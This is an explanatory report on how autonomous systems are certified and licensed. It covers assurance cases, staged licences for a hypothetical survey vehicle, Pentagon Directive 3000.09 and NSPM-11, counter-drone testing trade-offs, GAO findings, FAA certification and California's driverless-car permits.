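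Illinois will require independent audits of large developers. Regular audits could show whether a developer follows its own procedures, including when nothing has gone wrong. But unless auditors return before every release, some models will reach users without an audit.

The strongest reason to use several checks is that each may catch what another misses. If a developer, an outside evaluator and a regulator each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. If the evaluator and the regulator relied on the developer's tests, all three could miss it up to 30 per cent of the time, because a model that behaved well only in those tests would pass every check. Evaluators are therefore most useful when they design their own tests and choose which records to read.

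## How evidence becomes permission to operate

Someone with authority has to weigh the proofs, simulations, trials and mission records together before permitting a particular use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning so that this person can look for its weak points.

### An assurance case for the survey vehicle

Suppose the operator wants permission to run the survey vehicle unattended in one bay. The operator starts with a claim specific enough to be disproved, which is that the vehicle will return to its recovery point on at least 99 in 100 missions in that bay. The operator then argues that this will happen if four smaller claims are true, each of which needs evidence.

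| Smaller claim | Evidence | A doubt about it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety monitor sends the vehicle home in time, whatever the planner proposes | A proof covering the monitor and the procedure for going home | The developer has changed the code since the proof |
| The monitor's readings are accurate | Measurements from a tracked test range | The battery has aged since then |
| The current never exceeds 1 kilometre an hour | Two years of records from a buoy | The water may run faster away from the buoy |
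| Leaks, nets and other hazards rarely sink the vehicle | 299 missions without a loss | Crews launched only in calm weather |

If the 299 missions were typical of future ones, they would be enough to support the main claim. The case includes other evidence to cover conditions that rarely occurred in those missions.

Suppose local fishermen report that the tide runs at 2 kilometres an hour around the headland. As in the earlier energy example, a monitor designed for at most 1 kilometre an hour would turn the vehicle back too late to get home. The proof is still valid and the buoy's records are still correct, but they no longer support the claim because the buoy was in the wrong place. Engineers call this kind of doubt a *defeater*.

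The operator could measure the current at the headland in case the fishermen are wrong, exclude the headland from the claim, or set the monitor to allow for a current of 2 kilometres an hour. With the third option, a vehicle 12 kilometres out would have to turn back at 12 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 2.8 kWh instead of 2.2. The extra 0.6 kWh would be enough to cover a whole lane in still water.

Small doubts also add up. If the doubts are unrelated, an assessor who is 95 per cent confident in each of the four smaller claims can be only about 81 per cent confident that all four are true. The vehicle might still get home if one claim is false, but the assessor could no longer use the case to explain why.

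Developers usually write the case for their own system, and they want it to succeed. An authority can counter this bias by paying a separate team to look for defeaters and by requiring the case to list unresolved doubts.

Even when the safety case is sound, the decision to grant permission depends on what would be lost in a failure. If an uncrewed submarine costs $1 million and sinks on 1 mission in 100, the average loss is $10,000 a mission. The operator may gladly accept that for a map worth $50,000, but nobody would accept the same rate of sinking for a submarine with a crew.

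### Licensing by stages

An authority can approve an autonomous system for limited uses. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), written for IDA, proposes that authorities license these systems much as they license drivers. Each licence would permit a system to carry out stated missions, in stated surroundings, under a stated operating plan. Developers would support each licence with *dependability cases*, which are assurance cases extended from safety to reliability, security and performance. The licence would mean that the evidence is good enough for that use, even if some doubt remains.

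Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong wind pushes it off its path and makes its speed estimate less accurate, so it may hit trees, buildings or utility poles. The first licence might therefore cover only light winds over flat ground. Later licences would allow either stronger winds or obstacles, and only the final one would allow both. The combination comes last because a drone that can handle wind over an empty plain, and trees on a calm day, may still hit a tree in the wind. An authority could also stage the licence by degree of human control, starting with close supervision.

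For the survey vehicle, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Subgoals allowed | Strongest current | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey, surface, return | 0.5 km/h | A boat follows |
| 2 | All six | 0.5 km/h | A boat follows |
| 3 | All six | 1 km/h | A boat follows |
| 4 | All six | 1 km/h | None |

Decision logs from missions at one stage provide evidence for the next, but they can't show how the vehicle handles dangers that its current licence excludes, such as fast water. To get that evidence, testers have to take the vehicle slightly beyond its licence with a crew ready to intervene.

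The last stage is the hardest to rehearse because the boat's presence changes how the vehicle behaves. The vehicle's rules forbid it to begin surfacing while a ship is within 500 metres, so it cannot surface for a position fix if the boat stays closer than that. If engineers make the software ignore the boat, they are testing different software from the version they intend to license.

### Certifying one task at a time

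An authority can also use *task-based certification*, in which assessors approve each task separately, such as following a lane or surfacing, and allow missions made up of approved tasks. Testing six tasks in 50 conditions each takes 300 tests, far fewer than the 1,679,616 possible sequences of eight tasks. Assessors can also reuse the results, because a vehicle that can surface safely during a survey can probably do so during a search for a wreck.

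When a system chooses its own subgoals, this scheme can leave that choice untested. A vehicle certified for each of its six tasks might still inspect a rock when it should be returning home. Choosing the next subgoal has to count as a seventh task, with its own tests.

The order of tasks also matters. A vehicle that starts lane ten after a long inspection may have a worse position estimate than one that comes straight from lane nine. Each certificate should therefore state the conditions in which the task may begin, such as enough charge and a position error below 50 metres. In the technical appendices to the IDA proposal, Tate and colleagues point out that programmers already write such *preconditions* for software, and that these are easily turned into restrictions on a licence. Engineers may then be able to prove that the planner never starts a task while it believes a precondition is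 unmet.

Assessors also need a standard to judge the choices against. Tate and colleagues call this a *normative oracle*, an independent model of how the system ought to behave. For the survey vehicle, it could be a program that takes the true charge, current and position and lists the forbidden subgoals. The assessor then checks whether the vehicle chose any of them. Someone other than the planner's developer should write the program, or the program and the planner may contain the same mistake.

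### What should void a licence

A licence applies to a combination of software, hardware, missions, surroundings and people. Tate and colleagues expect many licences to cover a team of humans and machines, so replacing trained operators with untrained ones should void such a licence even if the vehicle stays the same.

The assurance case helps show how much of the approval a change affects. If a developer replaces the planner, the proof of the safety monitor still holds, but the evidence about the quality of the vehicle's choices no longer applies. A new battery has roughly the opposite effect. A new ferry route through the bay undermines the evidence about collisions, even though the vehicle is unchanged. The authority therefore needs to hear about changes in the bay as well as in the software.

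Systems that learn during use are harder to certify, and Tate and colleagues suggest that their testing may never end. If the survey vehicle adjusts its estimate of energy use after every mission, by mission fifty it will be running with settings that no one has tested. Tate and colleagues recommend recertifying such systems periodically. Engineers can make this easier by restricting what the vehicle may learn. For example, they could let it raise its estimate of energy use but never lower it below the certified figure, so that anything it learns can only send it home earlier. This protects the vehicle but reduces the time it has for mapping.

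### Where the comparison with people fails

Examiners who license people assume they have common sense, as well as the basic abilities that Porter and colleagues would test separately in a machine. A person surveying the bay who found a drifting lifeboat would stop and call for help, even though no examiner had ever mentioned lifeboats. The survey vehicle might classify the lifeboat as an obstacle, steer round it and finish the lane.

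People can often tell when a job is beyond them, and they have reasons to respect the limits of a licence, including fear of injury and prison. Fining a machine achieves nothing, so any penalty has to fall on its developer or operator. Tate and colleagues list age among the evidence for a driver's licence. A machine's closest equivalent is its hours of operation, which are weak evidence of maturity if they were all in easy conditions, such as calm water.

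Testing a machine also has advantages over testing a human operator. An examiner can put the vehicle's software through 100,000 simulated missions, read its code, and replay a single decision with one fact changed. If the software passes, the result applies to every identical copy, but those copies also share any flaw. Five hundred human operators would have different blind spots, whereas 500 copies of the vehicle might all misjudge the same kind of ferry.

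The restricted licence therefore carries over from people to machines much better than the short examination does. A machine should have to pass more tests than a person and should receive a more restricted licence.

### How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires approval for some autonomous systems. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so the survey vehicle would not need this approval. If the Navy gave the vehicle torpedoes and let it pick targets, the vehicle would normally need approval twice.

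| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The same, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine let them exercise it |
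| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in those conditions, and developers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first review, officials also check that the weapon is designed to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intends, and to stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. At the second review, they check that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

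Whether a weapon needs these reviews depends mainly on who selects its targets. The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that chooses its own route, search pattern and moment of attack is only *semi-autonomous* if a person picked the target, and it can skip both senior reviews. Much goal reasoning therefore gets no senior review, although the weapon must still be tested.

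A semi-autonomous weapon might become an autonomous one during a mission. Under the Pentagon's definition, a person may select a specific group of targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class such as "any tank of this model". *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to attack a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones start searching for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still pursuing the group that a person chose, and the definition does not settle the question. The drones would have formed a new subgoal after finding the tanks scattered, and that subgoal might have made the weapon autonomous.

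Intended use also matters. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission under supervision, but operators have used it with a person making the final decision to attack. Switching a weapon like this to autonomous use may take only a changed setting or a new order. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon to operate autonomously without the required approval, so the restriction depends partly on commanders obeying it.

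Some weapons that select targets are exempt from senior review. The main exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by striking objects rather than people. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify, although it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption is understandable because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, but firing that quickly leaves little time to correct a mistake.

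### What the directive demands of testers

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons covered by the directive must undergo verification, validation, and developmental and operational testing, no matter how the Pentagon buys them. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, consider opponents who adapt, and confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon using new data.

After the first round of operational testing, testers must check that any further change to the weapon has not weakened critical safety features. They should automate these checks where they can and look for new *operating states*, the conditions the weapon can be in at a given moment. If a change alters how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

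This works well for a machine with a short list of states. If the survey vehicle's six subgoals were its only states, there would be 36 possible transitions, including repeats, and a seventh subgoal would add 13 more. But if a language model can invent subgoals during the mission, no one can write the complete list. Retesting can also cancel the benefit of quick reprogramming, because a repair that takes a day to write might take two months to test.

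In 2023, the Department of Defense changed its wording on what testing is supposed to achieve. The original directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), stated that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. Under the 2023 policy statement, these measures only have to "provide sufficient confidence". The newer phrase is more accurate, because no finite number of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an opponent who adapts. However, the 2023 chapter on testing still uses "to ensure".

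Officials also have to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it contains no figures, so one official might accept 299 engagements without a failure while another wants 30,000. The department explains that minimising failures means reducing them to an acceptable level, because a weapon that never attacked anything would have the lowest risk.

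The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Testing and legal review are still required, but senior officials no longer check whether the testing was good enough. The directive sets no expiration date for a waiver.

An article in Lawfare welcomed the 2023 version for making clearer which systems need closer scrutiny, while Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Outsiders have little evidence about how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) reported in October that Pentagon officials had repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed.

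Officials do not always describe the rules accurately. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard. A commander might meet it by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then letting the weapon select individual targets. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

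### The order to rewrite the rules

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI used in national security.

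The first deadline was 3 September. No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The test methods were due on 3 October, but it is unclear whether anyone has published them. The memorandum required officials only to submit them for review, with publication "where appropriate", so they could be finished but unpublished.

There are reasons to keep parts of the test methods secret, since an opponent could look for situations the tests leave out. But if developers cannot see the methods, they may learn too late that their system does not record the data testers need. Common methods would at least let one agency reuse another's results. The memorandum also defines *robustness* as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. By that definition, testers would have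 to run the survey vehicle in currents stronger than its envelope allows, which many approval tests would leave out.

The memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing, so supporters of faster fielding and supporters of careful testing can both quote it. Its effect on testing depends largely on which barriers the new directive treats as unnecessary.

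The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous systems without waiting for the new text. Officials plan to have a new four-star command for uncrewed systems operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission includes building such systems rapidly and adapting them in use.

### How long to test before fielding

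Delays in testing counter-drone weapons can kill people, because soldiers under attack from drones need a defence now. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejecting "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to reform the long approval process for such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

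A calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a new weapon would save four soldiers a month, but has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that would kill 20 people before anyone corrected it. Fielding it immediately would lead to 2 deaths on average from the fault. A six-month test that was certain to find the fault would prevent those deaths, but 24 soldiers whom the weapon would have saved would die during the delay. If the weapon would save only one soldier in those six months, testing first would lead to fewer deaths on average.

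Early use also reveals what a test range leaves out, including an opponent's newest jammers and decoys. A developer who gets weekly reports from the front can respond to them, and more range testing would not provide the same information.

Critics can reply that the calculation relies on figures that only testing provides. Before testing, nobody can know whether the weapon will stop as many drones as its maker promised, and if it stops half as many, it will save fewer soldiers. The chance of a serious fault is just as uncertain.

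Senator Gallego (2026) also warned, in a letter to Hegseth a week after the President signed the memorandum, that weakening the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians, including people in countries that host American forces. After such an incident, a host country might restrict US access to its bases or airspace. Gallego argued that this gives opponents a reason to cause an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon fielded too quickly.

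This last point means the fault could happen more often than it would by accident. The damage could also go far beyond the people killed, since losing a base might leave other forces unprotected. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this danger and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory.

The argument that field use teaches developers also depends on somebody recording what happens. A project that fields a system early and does not monitor it takes the risk but does not learn from it. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO questioned officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The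 sample was small, and the answers may improve because some projects were at an early stage.

Staffing is another obstacle. GAO found that the Pentagon office that helps teach its responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Such shortages can make approval both slow and superficial, and hiring more people would help with both problems. Better methods can also save time. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO has been urging the Pentagon to learn from how leading companies develop and test their products.

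Hegseth argued in general terms in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That argument is plausible for a supervised weapon that shoots down drones over empty ground. Its mistakes would mostly destroy machines, a person could switch it off, and its records would come back every day. The argument is much less convincing for a weapon that chooses among vehicles or people after losing contact. Its mistakes could be far worse, and developers would learn little from early use because the records might never come back.

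Staged licensing would let the Pentagon act on this difference. Troops could receive a counter-drone weapon early, with permission to fire only at small uncrewed aircraft, within a fixed area and under supervision. Wider permission would require evidence from that use and from further tests. Commanders under pressure may treat the first stage as full approval, so the limits should be built into the software as well as written in the orders.

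### Legal reviews, aircraft and driverless cars

Lawyers review new weapons in a process separate from testing. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policies require legal reviews, including when the military modifies an autonomous weapon.

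Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon depend on the testers' results, because they need to know how well it distinguishes a tank from a bus, and in which conditions. They don't need this for a rifle, since they can assume that a soldier will decide whom to shoot. If an update changes the test results, it may change the legal answer. A weapon can pass legal review and still be unreliable, because the lawyers judge whether forces can use it lawfully, not how often it completes a mission.

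Civil aviation has a more demanding process. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design, then its production, then each aircraft, and it licenses the pilots separately. Its guidance for large airliners limits each failure that could cause a catastrophe to about one occurrence per billion flight hours. Showing this by flying alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, so engineers analyse how parts could fail together, add backups, and develop the most critical software under strict rules. This approach suits an autopilot better than a planner, because engineers can write down what an autopilot should do. That difference is one reason run-time assurance concentrates on the monitor and backup.

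The FAA is also more independent than the Pentagon's reviewers. It does not buy the airliners it approves or need them for a war, whereas the Pentagon buys weapons, uses them and decides whether they are ready. Pentagon officials understand the military need better than an outsider would, but they also feel pressure to meet it.

Driverless cars face less federal scrutiny before they reach the road. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. The federal regulator can seek a recall if a defect appears later. California also requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and serving the public. California's system is close to the staged licensing that Tate and colleagues proposed.

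California can also withdraw part of a permission, as it did this autumn when it barred Waymo from freeways after the company's cars drove into closed lanes. It could act because other people were on those roads and the cars' mistakes became known within weeks. An authority that licenses a vehicle to work alone under water, or a weapon to work without a communications link, may take much longer to learn of mistakes that would justify withdrawing the licence.
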